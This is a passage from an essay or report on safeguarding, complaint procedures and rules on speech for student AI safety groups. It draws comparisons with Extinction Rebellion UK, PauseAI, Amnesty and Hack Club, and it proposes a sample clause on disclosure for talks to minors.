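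Turnover among student organisers makes complaints harder to handle. A student who complains in May about a spring retreat may find that the person handling the complaint graduated in June. Extinction Rebellion UK asks teams that deal with the public to include safeguarding in the induction of new volunteers, so that knowledge isn't lost when people leave, and repeats the training each year. It also expects participants to disclose any relevant history, but people with something to hide have good reason not to. If each year's committee starts without its predecessor's records, a person whom one committee removed can return under the next.

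A student group can partly solve this by sending serious complaints to a university office, which will still exist in five years. It should also use an email address that belongs to the role, as PauseAI and Amnesty do, because emails to a named student go unanswered after graduation.

Hack Club has the strongest means of making organisers comply. Organisers must report every incident within 18 hours, and those who don't may lose the right to run future events. This works because local organisers want Hack Club's support. An independent AI safety group has no head office, but a foundation that funds its retreats could require a working complaints procedure.

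It's hard to know how well these codes work in practice. PauseAI keeps confidential records, Extinction Rebellion UK reviews anonymised reports after each case, and Hack Club holds a debrief after each event, but their policies don't commit them to publishing even the number of complaints. A group may have no reported incidents because it is safe or because its members don't know whom to tell.

### Whether content rules would chill student speech

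Student societies exist partly so that people can argue for unpopular views, and nobody expects a socialist society to argue for capitalism each week. If a university required AI safety groups to balance every talk, organisers might avoid the subject for fear of complaints, and pupils would hear about it only from videos. At American public universities, the requirement could also conflict with the First Amendment.

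Vague rules are the most dangerous, even when a group adopts them itself. Hack Club prohibits "violent" content in presentations and lets staff decide what counts, which makes sense for a coding event. A similar rule at an AI safety group could rule out an honest statement about extinction. Bans on "alarmism" or "downplaying risk" would let a majority silence members who are more worried or more sceptical than the rest. Members have even more reason to keep quiet when a committee can remove people without explanation.

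Rules about disclosure and procedure avoid most of these problems, because people can follow them whatever they believe. A group could adopt something like this:

> When we speak to under-18s or teach an introductory course, we say who we are, who pays for us and what we hope people will do afterwards. If we give a probability, we say what it refers to and by when, and we mention informed people who disagree. We don't take sign-ups during the session. Members can say whatever they like in their own name.

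A listener with no view on AI could tell whether a speaker had followed the code. It doesn't require equal time for the other side, and it doesn't apply to debates, protests or members' own posts. It would still deter some speech, since a nervous student might decide that another page of rules isn't worth the trouble. That effect would probably be small compared with that of the consent forms, training and three months' notice that MIT already asks for.

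Critics who think the message itself harms children could fairly call this clause weak, because a speaker could follow it and still give a terrifying talk. Under a stricter rule on frightening content, someone would again have to decide what counts as frightening, and a student committee is poorly qualified to decide that for 13-year-olds. Their teacher can judge better, and the speaker could send the teacher the slides a week beforehand.
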